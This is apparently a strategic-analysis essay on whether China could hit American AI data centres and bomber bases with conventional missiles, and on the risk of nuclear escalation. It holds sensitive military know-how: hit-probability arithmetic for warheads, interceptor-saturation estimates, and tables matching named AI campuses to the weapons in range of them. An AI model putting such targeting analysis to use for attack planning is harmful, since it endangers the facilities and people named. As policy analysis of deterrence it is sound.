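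More error builds up during re-entry. On a minimum-energy path, a warhead comes down at about 43 degrees to the horizontal after flying 1,000 km, but at only 18 degrees after flying 12,000 km. The shallower path takes it through some 300 km of air below an altitude of 100 km, about twice as much as the steeper one. It also magnifies small errors in height, so a warhead 10 m too low lands about 30 m short.

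Throughout that descent, winds and air density differ slightly from the forecast. The heat shield is designed to burn away, but it rarely does so evenly, and a lopsided nose pushes the warhead gently to one side. Engineers make ordinary warheads spin so that these pushes partly cancel out, but the warheads cannot correct the remaining error because they have no means of steering.

A manoeuvring warhead can correct such errors with small flaps or by shifting weight inside its body. To do so, it must determine its position, which it can do by measuring its own acceleration, receiving satellite navigation signals, or comparing a radar picture of the ground with a stored map. The American Pershing II, a nuclear missile fielded in 1983, used the radar method and achieved a CEP of about 30 m at a range of 1,800 km.

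Doing the same at the end of an intercontinental flight is harder. The warhead re-enters nearly twice as fast as a Pershing II did, so each kilogram carries more than three times as much energy, most of which turns into heat. As with a glide vehicle, plasma can interfere with the warhead's guidance. Slowing down to prevent this gives defenders near the target more time and reduces the energy of the impact. At 2.9 km per second, an object carries about as much kinetic energy as the same mass of TNT releases.

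China has more relevant experience than most countries. It already fields manoeuvring warheads on the DF-21 and DF-26, which need them to have much chance of hitting a ship. Schneider cites a 2021 statement by General John Hyten, then America's second most senior military officer, that China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests in five years while the United States had carried out nine. This experience makes it plausible that China could eventually build an accurate intercontinental warhead, but no publicly known test has demonstrated one. China's 2024 launch of a DF-31B into the Pacific showed that the missile could fly 11,000 km, but outsiders do not know how close the warhead came to its aimpoint.

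### The chance of hitting a missile silo

CEP can be turned into the probability of a hit. Assume that a warhead's errors follow the same bell curve in every direction and centre on the aimpoint. The probability P that it lands within a distance r is then

P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

If r equals the CEP, this gives one half, as it should by definition. Suppose a conventional warhead has to land within 6.5 m of a missile silo to destroy it. With a CEP of 30 m, like the Pershing II's, r/CEP is 0.217 and its square is 0.047, so the probability is about 3 per cent. With a CEP of 10 m, the square is 0.42 and the probability is about 25 per cent. Tripling the accuracy therefore makes the warhead about eight times as likely to destroy the silo.

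The formula covers only warheads that arrive and explode. It also assumes the attacker knows the target's exact position. A map error of 5 m, which would not matter for a nuclear warhead, would use up most of the margin here.

Two studies of American weapons conclude that silos are vulnerable to conventional attack, contrary to what these numbers suggest. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, calculated how close a conventional weapon has to land by comparing the ground motion from nuclear explosions at the surface with that from conventional explosives that burrow into the earth first. Snyder found that American long-range cruise missiles have a chance of destroying a silo that is "typically well above 90%", about the same as that of American nuclear missiles. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional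 Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that American hypersonic weapons would do about as well as nuclear ones if they were as accurate as their designers intend. Sanchez focuses on glide vehicles but considers the results applicable to ballistic re-entry vehicles too.

The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. In the example where the warhead must land within 6.5 m of its aim point, reducing the CEP to 3 m raises the probability of success to 96 per cent, close to Snyder's result. A modern cruise missile can achieve this accuracy because it flies below the speed of sound and steers all the way to the target. It is unknown whether a warhead on a Chinese ICBM could do the same. Sanchez's conclusion depends on design goals, which weapons do not always meet. Both studies also concern American weapons, so they show what is physically possible but little about what China can do now.

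A missile silo is unusually strong, or "hardened" in military terms. It is built of thick reinforced concrete with a heavy lid so that the missile inside can survive a nuclear explosion some distance away. Most things on a military base are unhardened, and some are fragile. A bomber parked in the open is full of fuel and has a thin aluminium or composite skin, so fragments from an explosion that missed it by a wide margin could ground it for months.

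Ukraine showed that parked bombers are vulnerable in June 2025, when small drones launched from trucks inside Russia hit bombers on several airfields. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft. Each drone carried only a few kilograms of explosive, but its operator could guide it to a particular part of a wing. An ICBM's conventional warhead would be less precise but much more powerful. Bombers would be a much more obvious target than silos for a Chinese planner considering how to use conventional ICBMs.

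### A hypothetical raid on American bomber bases

If China fired two dozen conventionally armed DF-41s, each with one warhead, at American bomber bases, the damage would depend on their accuracy. The DF-41 exists, but the conventional version is hypothetical, and so is its accuracy at full range. A warhead with a CEP of 10 m would probably damage a bomber parked at its aimpoint. If the CEP were 100 m, half the warheads would land more than 100 m away, and many would hit empty tarmac. The example therefore shows only what China might gain if it solved the engineering problems.

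American interceptors might stop some of the warheads, but their test record is an unreliable guide to how many. The system built to stop ICBMs has hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. That record could overstate its current performance, because the crews knew roughly when a target would come and no test used an ICBM-class target until 2017. Real attackers would choose when to launch and would add decoys. The record could also understate current performance, because the United States has improved the interceptors since some of the early failures.

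The small number of interceptors probably matters more than their exact success rate. In 2025 the United States had 44, in Alaska and California, and had sized the system for an attack by North Korea. Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead and their failures are unrelated. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 per cent of those engaged, though the defence would do worse if one design fault could make all four miss. Engaging 11 warheads this way would use up the stock, so more than half of the two dozen in this example would face no interceptor, at least until the United States builds much of Golden Dome.

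The damage from a raid would depend heavily on where the bombers were. A DF-41 would take a little over half an hour to arrive, and American satellites would detect its launch almost at once. Until 1991 the US Air Force kept some bombers armed and fuelled on the runway, with crews who could take off within about 15 minutes. Bombers on that kind of alert might escape most of a raid, but bombers in their usual peacetime condition would not. In a war that had already begun, some would be in the air or at other airfields, and a Chinese planner would not know exactly where.

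The United States could also protect the bombers by spreading them over more airfields, which would force China to use more missiles, or by building concrete shelters for them. A strong enough shelter would make the warhead's accuracy matter much more. Shelters for aircraft as large as a B-52 would be expensive, but much cheaper than replacing the fleet.

A conventional strike on the American mainland could still serve a military purpose if the missiles were accurate enough. Bombers are America's main means of attacking China from home. If a few dozen missiles could disable a large share of them, the PLA would have a military reason to want conventional ICBMs, apart from frightening the public. For the same reason, bomber bases would be more attractive targets for the first few missiles than almost any civilian target.

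### What a conventional ICBM might cost

An ICBM is an expensive way to deliver a conventional warhead, but intercepting one is also expensive. An American interceptor costs about $70 million, so firing four at each warhead would cost the defender about $280 million per warhead. China has not published a price for the DF-41, but if it costs less than $280 million, the attacker would spend less than the defender.

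The targets can be worth more than the missiles. A new B-21 bomber costs roughly $700 million, and the United States no longer builds the B-2. If a conventional DF-41 cost $100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, two dozen would cost $2.4 billion. China could afford that, since it spends more than $200 billion a year on its armed forces.

The case for conventional ICBMs is weaker against cheaper or tougher targets. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million, so at the same illustrative price of $100 million, one conventional DF-41 would cost as much as 50 Tomahawks. A country that can bring cruise missiles close enough will nearly always prefer them. China would have to send a submarine across the Pacific to do that, which adds the price of the submarine and the risk of losing it. An ICBM needs no such voyage and arrives in half an hour. Its price could be reasonable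 for a handful of very valuable targets, but it would be far too expensive for a long bombing campaign.

The real price could be well above any such guess. Developing a manoeuvring warhead that survives intercontinental re-entry could cost a great deal, and that cost would add more to the price of each warhead if China built only a few.

American experience suggests that the risk of provoking a nuclear response is an obstacle, in addition to cost. The United States considered putting conventional warheads on its submarine-launched Trident missiles, but Congress cancelled the project. Lawmakers feared that an adversary would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack and reply with nuclear weapons, according to a Congressional Budget Office report quoted by The War Zone. The United States has since generally used different types of missile for conventional and nuclear warheads, and has turned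 to conventional hypersonic missiles launched from ships and submarines.

China might decide differently than the United States did about a conventional Trident. The United States had bombers, overseas bases and thousands of cruise missiles, so the weapon would have added only speed. China has no comparable way to reach Texas or Virginia, so such a weapon is more valuable to it. The Diplomat rightly warns against assuming that China shares American worries.

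Less convincingly, the article also cites Chinese ICBM units' training to survive conventional attacks as evidence that the PLA probably sees no added nuclear risk in firing conventional ICBMs. The PLA could expect conventional attacks on its nuclear missiles and still fear how the United States would react to an incoming ICBM.

### The nuclear force wants the same missiles

China cannot use a DF-41 for nuclear retaliation if it carries a conventional warhead. China's leaders have spent heavily on nuclear forces in recent years. The Department of Defense estimated in 2023 that the country had more than 500 operational nuclear warheads and would probably have over 1,000 by 2030. Those warheads need delivery systems, so setting aside two dozen missiles for conventional use would compete with the state's highest military priority.

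Two dozen missiles, however, would be only 6 per cent of the 400 ICBMs that the Pentagon estimated China had in its 2024 report. Launchers are not obviously scarce either. By the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' count, China has 66 more ICBM launchers than nuclear warheads assigned to them, so at least 66 launchers have no nuclear warhead, and more if some missiles carry several.

After the discovery of at least 200 new silos, The Diplomat asked in 2021 whether the missiles in them might have a conventional role. The surplus of silos leaves room for one, but it has simpler explanations. China may have built silos faster than it could build warheads to fill them, or it may want to keep some empty so that an attacker wastes weapons on them. Putting conventional missiles in the same fields would undermine the second purpose, because firing one would show the United States that its silo had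 been loaded. It would also give American commanders a reason to strike fields that hold nuclear missiles.

Mobile launchers would avoid some of that trouble, but the crews would need separate training and the warheads separate storage. The PLA already operates the DF-26, a missile aimed at Guam, with both nuclear and conventional warheads, and crews can reportedly swap one for the other. The same arrangement may be less acceptable for the intercontinental force, which is supposed to guarantee China's survival.

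China could also avoid the competition by developing a larger conventional missile from the DF-27. Flying 12,000 km instead of 8,000 km requires only about 10 per cent more speed at engine cut-off, but roughly 30 per cent more launch mass for each kilogram left at that point. Building the missile would take only factory space and engineers from the nuclear force. If the DF-27 already has an accurate manoeuvring warhead, which is the hardest part to develop, designers could adapt it, although it would have to withstand more heat on the longer flight.

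## Which AI sites lie within reach

None of the largest American AI campuses is within the stated range of a conventional weapon launched from China. The nearest, in Wisconsin, is about 9,100 km from China's north-eastern corner, 1,100 km beyond the DF-27 missile's maximum range. The DF-27 could reach data centres in Washington State and Oregon, but these are mainly cloud sites, which store data and run software for many customers.

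### Running campuses and planned ones

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best public data on the locations of frontier AI sites, the data centre campuses that train or run the most capable models. It estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it tracked 99 AI data centres worldwide with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power (the electricity their computing hardware can draw). Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas has the most tracked sites (15), followed by Ohio and Virginia (seven each) and Nebraska and Iowa (four each).

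The table below combines the five largest running campuses with the five largest planned ones. Two campuses are on both lists, which leaves eight. The planned figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Distances are great-circle distances from China's north-eastern corner, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| State | Owner or main user | Running IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Distance (km) |
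|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 in 2027 | 9,700 |
| Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 | 9,200 |
| Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | – | 9,600 |
| Ohio | Meta | 676 | – | 9,500 |
| Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | – | 10,100 |
| Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 in 2028 | 9,100 |
| New Mexico | OpenAI | – | 1,750 in 2028 | 9,200 |
| Louisiana | Meta | – | 1,632 in 2028 | 9,900 |

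A dash means only that the campus is missing from the relevant top five. The figure for Wisconsin's running capacity comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which reposts Epoch AI's data from 18 November. The map then showed 76 sites operating and 20 under construction. A site can be listed as operating when only part of it is running. Wisconsin is an extreme case, since its planned capacity is about six times its current capacity.

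These numbers change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI put the Tennessee campus at 946 MW, behind Indiana, and a few weeks later at 1,246 MW, well ahead. Epoch AI says about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the Tennessee campus could plausibly have anything from 890 to 1,740 MW. It may not be the largest, but errors in these estimates don't affect whether a missile can reach it.

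Northern Virginia, about 9,800 km from China's north-eastern corner, has long been the data centre industry's main hub. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* cites Synergy Research Group figures that put nearly 12 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity there, meaning the very large data centres run by companies such as Amazon and Google. The region grew mostly before the AI boom, and none of the five largest AI campuses is there. Virginia therefore matters less for frontier AI than Tennessee, Indiana and Texas, though it leads in cloud computing.

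The pattern could look different in a year. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction at several sites in early November and planned to add about 13 GW in 2027. They had identified locations for more than 9 GW of the 13 GW. No single company has ever built so much so fast, so the plan may well slip. If even half of it succeeds, SpaceX will add capacity equal to a large fraction of what Epoch AI now tracks worldwide.

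### The data centres of Washington and Oregon

The main data centre clusters in Washington and Oregon are 7,200 to 7,400 km from China's north-eastern corner, within the DF-27's stated maximum range of 8,000 km. Oregon comes directly after northern Virginia and Beijing on TechRadar's list of the largest hyperscale markets.

Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), an environmental campaign group, counted more than 100 data centre campuses, some still in development, in the 12 counties along the Columbia River, which forms much of the border between Washington and Oregon. Existing and planned capacity there could together reach 4 GW. The group does not give separate figures for each, and it complains that Microsoft, Google and Amazon keep their energy use secret. The 4 GW also covers every kind of data centre, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 15.7 GW.

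It is hard to tell how much of this capacity serves frontier AI. Neither state has any of the largest campuses that Epoch AI lists. But cloud companies rent out access to the most capable models, and they can install AI chips in data centres they built for other work. Some northwestern sites therefore probably run frontier models for customers, even if nobody trains the largest ones there.

The region's share of American computing is likely to shrink. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* uses a count from February 2026 that includes data centres of all kinds:

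| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 398 | 287 |
| Texas | 296 | 170 |
| Georgia | 94 | 141 |
| Ohio | 166 | 57 |
| Oregon | 115 | 27 |
| Washington | 124 | 11 |

Washington and Oregon together have 239 operating data centres, not far behind Texas, but only 38 planned. Data centres vary widely in size, though, and some projects are large. In November 2026 Amazon revealed plans for a 300 MW campus in Washington, according to Baxtel's *Pacific Northwest Data Center Market*. The same trade directory reports that Oregon's governor has paused state environmental permits for new and expanded data centres. Most of the growth is happening beyond the DF-27's range, for reasons unrelated to China.

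Even the existing northwestern sites are within reach only if the DF-27's maximum range is near the top of the Pentagon's estimate, because a missile with a range of only 7,000 km would reach none of the main clusters. Launching from around Harbin raises the distance to between 7,800 and 8,000 km, which leaves almost no margin, and the sites are out of range from southern Jilin.

Northern California and northern Nevada also have data centres, roughly 7,800 km from China's north-eastern corner. That is so close to the limit of the DF-27's range that it is unclear from public figures whether the missile could reach them. Alaska and Hawaii, the states the DF-27 can reach most easily, have none of the largest AI campuses.

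If China wanted only to respond in kind, it might not need to hit one of the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, at 7 per cent of the Tennessee campus's. If the United States had bombed a Chinese site of that size, China could respond on the same scale without striking a gigawatt campus in the Midwest. A large cloud data centre in the Northwest might be a fair equivalent, at least in computing terms.

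### Regions and weapons

The next table shows whether China could reach each region with the three kinds of conventional weapon it might use. "Within stated range" means a launcher in China's north-eastern corner could reach the region if the Pentagon's figure for maximum range is correct. "Only after an ocean crossing" means a ship or submarine would first have to sail close enough to the American coast.

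| Region | Distance (km) | Land-based missiles | Bombers | Sea-launched cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Oregon | 7,200–7,400 | Within stated range | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
| Nebraska and Iowa | 8,900 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
| Wisconsin, Indiana and Ohio | 9,100–9,500 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
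| Central Texas | 9,600 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
| Western Tennessee | 9,700 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
| Northern Virginia | 9,800 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |
| Georgia | 10,100 | Not with any fielded weapon | Not with any fielded weapon | Only after an ocean crossing |

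The land-based missile column depends entirely on the DF-27, the only weapon in the Department of Defense's table with enough range. The bomber column assumes that an H-6 takes off from China rather than Russia and does not refuel.

The column for sea-launched missiles is based on the assumptions most favorable to China, including that Chinese submarines carry a land-attack missile with a range of 2,000 km, which is unconfirmed. Every row in the column has the same answer, but the voyages required are very different. A submarine would only have to cross the Pacific to threaten Washington and Oregon, and it could also reach central Texas from the waters off southern California or Mexico. To threaten the main sites in the other regions, it would have to make the much longer voyage to the Atlantic or the Gulf.

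The campus OpenAI plans in New Mexico, one of the largest, is too far for the DF-27 to reach but would also be in range of a cruise missile launched from the Pacific. It will not be complete until 2028, by which time China will probably have more guided-missile submarines.

### With an H-20 or a conventional ICBM

An operational H-20 would change less than its reputation suggests. Even on the highest estimate of its range, it could reach only about 7,000 km from an airfield in China's north-eastern corner, 200 to 400 km short of the main clusters in Washington and Oregon. A small amount of aerial refuelling would close that gap.

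The rest of the country would be much harder to strike. Northern Indiana is 2,200 km beyond the H-20's reach, so the bomber would need enough extra fuel to fly 4,400 km for the round trip. For northern Virginia it would need enough for 5,600 km, more than half its maximum unrefuelled range. On the shortest route to the Midwest, it would also have to fly deep into Canadian airspace before it could launch. An H-20 would therefore put the Northwest at greater risk long before it threatened the largest AI campuses.

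If China put a conventional warhead on a full-range ICBM, every "not with any fielded weapon" entry in the land-based column would become "within stated range". Georgia, the most distant region in the table, is 10,100 km from China's north-eastern corner, and China's shortest-range ICBM can fly about 11,200 km. A heavy payload and a launch site farther inland would reduce that margin, and accuracy would still be a harder problem than range.

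### Why losing a campus need not stop a programme

An AI programme occupies more than one building, and its most valuable product, the trained model, is easy to copy. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is a two-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another state in less than half an hour. Destroying the campus that trained the model would not affect a copy stored elsewhere.

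The same is largely true of a model that is still in training. Developers regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not force them to start again. A checkpoint is usually several times larger than the weights alone, but a fast connection can still copy it in hours. If the developer keeps recent checkpoints at another site, it would lose the work done since the last copy in an attack, plus the time needed to find enough other chips.

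Several leading developers already use more than one large campus. AIAIAI.FYI lists Anthropic as a user of the Indiana and Tennessee sites. OpenAI uses the Texas campus and probably Microsoft's campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin. No single strike could take out all of either company's capacity.

AI computing capacity is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This concentration is not necessarily a weakness, because a company with campuses in many states can move work between them without negotiating with a competitor.

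The largest campus, in Tennessee, has 1,246 MW of IT power, which is 8 per cent of the total that Epoch AI tracks. In September, the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database had an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity. The Tennessee campus therefore probably has nearer 4 per cent of the world total, although its chips are newer than average and do more computing per megawatt.

Spreading AI work across sites gives a programme less protection against attacks that affect many sites at once. Cyberattacks, attacks on power grids and covert sabotage could also disrupt the programme, and none of them depends on missile range.

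### What happened after the Gulf attacks

Damage to cloud data centres in the Persian Gulf gives some evidence of how long a disruption can last. In early March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

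Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. The regional business news site EnterpriseAM reported in March that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial apps were running again after moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand. At one bank in the Emirates, the app and contact centre were still down.

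The physical sites took far longer to restore. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months and urged customers to move whatever they could, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. The Bahrain operation was still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the attacks, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS had concluded that it could not recover data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, but said most customers had resumed operations in other regions.

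The attacks therefore disabled buildings for more than half a year but interrupted many of the services inside them for only days. This is good evidence that ordinary cloud work can move, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a delivery app needs a tiny fraction of a data centre and can easily find room in another. A developer that lost a gigawatt of AI chips would need capacity that hardly anyone has to spare. Haranas quotes the head of a company that works with AWS as saying that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is.

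### How much depends on a few campuses

The largest training runs are the hardest work to move. Each chip handles part of the calculation, and the chips must constantly exchange results, which works best when they are close together on very fast connections. Links between distant campuses carry less data and add delay, so chips can be idle more of the time. This is one reason companies build very large sites, and Epoch AI observes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

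Epoch AI estimates that the Tennessee campus has computing power equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A training run that took three months using the whole campus would take a little over four months at the Texas campus, which has the equivalent of about 1 million, and nearly six in Georgia, which has about 770,000. To move the run, the developer would also have to persuade the new site's owner to clear out all its other work first. Few campuses in the world would be large enough to make the move worthwhile.

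This example probably overstates how much depends on one campus, since Epoch AI points out that companies often divide a campus among many tasks and users. Companies are also learning to train models across several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls this a growing focus for the industry and cites two Google clusters, one spread across Nebraska and Iowa and the other in Ohio. If multi-site training works well at the largest scale, losing one campus would slow a training run but not end it.

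However, the five largest running campuses already have 28 per cent of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks, and the IT power of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The five largest planned campuses would together have 9.1 GW by 2028, more than half of what all 99 tracked sites have today. Other sites will grow too, so the concentration may not increase, but the most demanding training runs could still depend on a few sites.

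A rough calculation shows what losing a share of capacity would mean for a developer that is growing quickly. If its capacity doubles every T months and it suddenly loses a fraction f, the time it needs to get back to where it was is

t = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If the developer's capacity doubles every ten months, losing a quarter of it sets the developer back about four months, and losing half sets it back ten. The formula assumes that the developer keeps growing at the same rate after the attack, which may be too optimistic if chips are scarce or investors lose confidence. It also treats all capacity as interchangeable, which is least true for the largest training runs.

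A four-month delay would not end a rival's AI programme, but a state that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might consider it well worth having. Strategists who expect attacks on AI projects usually have such a state in mind. To gain those months, the attacker would need to hit the campuses on which its rival's largest training runs depended. For China, those campuses are in places such as Tennessee, Indiana and Texas, at least 1,000 km beyond the DF-27's maximum range.

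## Nuclear escalation and the decision to strike

If China fired a DF-27 at a data centre in Oregon, American officers would have about half an hour before impact, and they could not determine for certain from their measurements in that time whether the warhead was nuclear. A Chinese leader would have to weigh the possible American reaction against the modest damage from one conventional warhead.

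### What American sensors would show

Satellites would detect the launch first. Their infrared sensors can pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust about a minute after lift-off. The Pentagon says China's own warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The United States has run such satellites for far longer and is probably at least as quick.

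While a missile's engines burn, its launch site, its heading, the brightness of its exhaust and the length of the burn help analysts identify its type. Once the engines stop, the warhead is much fainter, and radars have to take over. A radar in Alaska could follow an ordinary warhead high above the atmosphere, and its operators could soon predict roughly where the warhead would land. The radar could not show them whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional, because engineers can put either kind of charge in shells of the same shape and weight.

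A glide vehicle would reveal less. It flies so low that a ground radar might detect it less than three minutes before it passed overhead, and it can turn, so nobody could be sure of its target.

The table below gives approximate times for a flight of 8,000 km.

| Time after launch | What Washington would probably know | What it would not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 minutes | A large missile has left north-eastern China | Its type, target and warhead |
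| 3–5 minutes | The probable type, the heading and the number of missiles | The exact target and the warhead |
| 10–25 minutes | The impact area of an ordinary warhead, but much less about a glide vehicle | The warhead |
| About 30 minutes | Whether the explosion was nuclear | – |

The uncertainty ends on impact, because American satellites also carry sensors that recognise the flash of a nuclear explosion.

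The satellites might well identify a DF-27, since American intelligence followed at least one of its test flights closely. But identifying the missile may not show whether its warhead is nuclear. The Pentagon's 2024 report mentioned nuclear payloads for the DF-27, though its loose wording leaves it unclear whether they were a fact or a possibility. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM and ASBM*, counts the DF-27 among the missile families with both nuclear-capable and conventional versions, and warns that using them could lead to misinterpretation in a crisis.

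A conventional DF-41 would be easier to mistake for a nuclear attack than a DF-27, because Americans already know the DF-41 as a nuclear weapon. In a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney suggests that China might be especially reluctant to attack data centres with long-range missiles because the United States could not tell that the warheads were non-nuclear. Delaney names only the DF-41 and DF-5B. Using the DF-27 reduces the risk of confusion but does not remove it.

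The target area adds to the confusion because it also contains American nuclear forces. Washington State has some of the data centres within the DF-27's reach and the home base of America's Pacific nuclear-missile submarines. Montana, also largely within range, has about a third of the country's nuclear missile silos. For most of its flight, a DF-27 heading for a data centre could look like an attack on these forces. Weichert uses the example of a conventional strike on the submarine base and fears that a president who could not distinguish it from a nuclear strike might feel compelled to reply with nuclear weapons.

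### Why a president might wait

The pressure on the president would depend on what the United States could lose by waiting. Its roughly 400 land-based nuclear missiles sit in fixed silos, and a large enough attack could destroy many of them. The United States therefore keeps the option of launching them before enemy warheads land. After officers had assessed the warning and set aside time to carry out an order, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

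That deadline matters much less if only a few missiles are coming. An attacker would need hundreds of accurate warheads to destroy the silos, and the American submarines at sea would survive even that. A president who saw six missiles heading for the Northwest would lose little by waiting to find out what they carried. Even one nuclear warhead exploding high above the country could damage electronics over a wide area, but the submarines could still retaliate afterwards.

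If China fired only a handful of missiles, uncertainty about whether they carried nuclear warheads would be more likely to make U.S. leaders hesitate than launch a nuclear response. They would have another reason to wait if conventional missiles had already hit Alaska or Hawaii. A raid by dozens of missiles on bomber bases would be far more dangerous, because it would destroy aircraft that carry nuclear weapons even if every Chinese warhead were conventional.

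In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that ambiguity after a launch could cause escalation only in a conflict involving the United States or Russia, because no other country could begin a nuclear reply before the incoming weapons exploded. China has been developing that ability. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for such a reply, and reports that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024 as practice. Chinese officers may soon face the same half-hour of uncertainty about American missiles.

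American B-2 and B-52 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Neither bombers nor cruise missiles produce the bright rocket exhaust that warning satellites detect, so if B-2s attacked an AI site in China, the country might have no clear warning before the explosions.

Ambiguity about warheads could also lead to escalation without China ever firing at the American mainland. The Diplomat (2020) described this risk for the DF-26, which China arms with both conventional and nuclear warheads. If the United States destroyed a DF-26 launcher to protect its ships, it might be destroying part of China's nuclear force, even if it did not intend to. The same would apply to the DF-27 if a nuclear version exists. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would be eager to find the launchers that threatened its carriers, and Beijing might mistake their loss for the start of a campaign to disarm it.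 This risk seems at least as serious as that of a mistake by a radar crew.

### Crossing one threshold without the other

Before the DF-27, a Chinese missile attack on the continental United States would have been nuclear, so it would have crossed two lines at once. With a conventional missile, China could strike the mainland without crossing the nuclear line. Sugden calls such lines firebreaks, meaning limits on force that one side sets for itself or that both enemies observe. Some of the clearest in past wars have separated homelands from outlying areas, military from civilian targets, and conventional from nuclear weapons. A conventional DF-27 strike on a commercial data centre in Oregon would cross the first two but not the third.

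A conventional option could make Chinese threats easier to believe. Few people would expect China to start a nuclear war over one bombed data centre, since the United States could destroy China in return. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *China’s long-range DF-27 missiles are a game changer* makes the general point that the threshold for using nuclear weapons is so high that it is hard to make credible threats with them. A conventional strike on Oregon is easier to imagine. An American president considering bombing a site in China would have to take that risk into account and might decide against the attack.

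If both governments trust that a war will stay non-nuclear, each may feel freer to start one, a problem that scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Sugden describes a split between optimists, who think nuclear arsenals also deter conventional attacks on a homeland, and pessimists, who think they deter only attacks that threaten a country's existence.

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 offers some support for the pessimists. The two nuclear-armed neighbours attacked each other's air bases with conventional missiles and drones for four days despite the risk of nuclear retaliation, and neither used nuclear weapons. But the conflict was short, and the two countries had decades of experience of fighting each other, so it may be a poor guide to a first Chinese strike on the American mainland.

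Sugden also gives two reasons why leaders might respect the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They may care mainly about effects, since nuclear war could bring destruction with no obvious stopping point, or they may regard nuclear use as wrong in itself. One missile on a data centre would be well short of nuclear war by either standard. A conventional campaign that blacked out several states could weaken restraint based on effects, because the damage might start to resemble that of a nuclear attack. Sugden adds that the line may weaken as a war goes on, and that conventional strikes on a homeland are most likely under stalemate and the prospect of a long war.

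### American and Chinese nuclear policy

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved them for extreme circumstances, which could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear forces and their warning systems. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this could cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Biden administration's 2022 review also referred to extreme circumstances. The administration rejected a no-first-use pledge partly because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States.

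The trigger is deliberately vague in both documents. The loss of one commercial data centre would hardly count as extreme. The DF-27 can reach Alaska much more easily than Oregon, and a strike on a warning radar there might count even with a conventional warhead.

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. If Americans fully believed this, they could assume that any Chinese missile fired before the United States had used a nuclear weapon was conventional. The Diplomat doubted in 2020 that the pledge would much affect American assumptions about an incoming DF-26, because many officials were already sceptical of it.

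The Pentagon thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter conventional intervention as well as nuclear attack, which blurs their purpose and raises the risk of unintended escalation. It does not claim that China has dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes, which makes it slightly less safe to assume that a small salvo is conventional.

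Sugden finds two further gaps in the pledge. China has not disclosed how it would respond to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. Its doctrine of "active defense" also holds that China is justified in striking once it has established that an enemy intends to attack, which is in tension with a promise to wait. By contrast, the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) attributes some officials' belief that China has abandoned the policy to worst-case assumptions made under uncertainty. It describes these worst-case predictions as possible but not necessarily the most likely.

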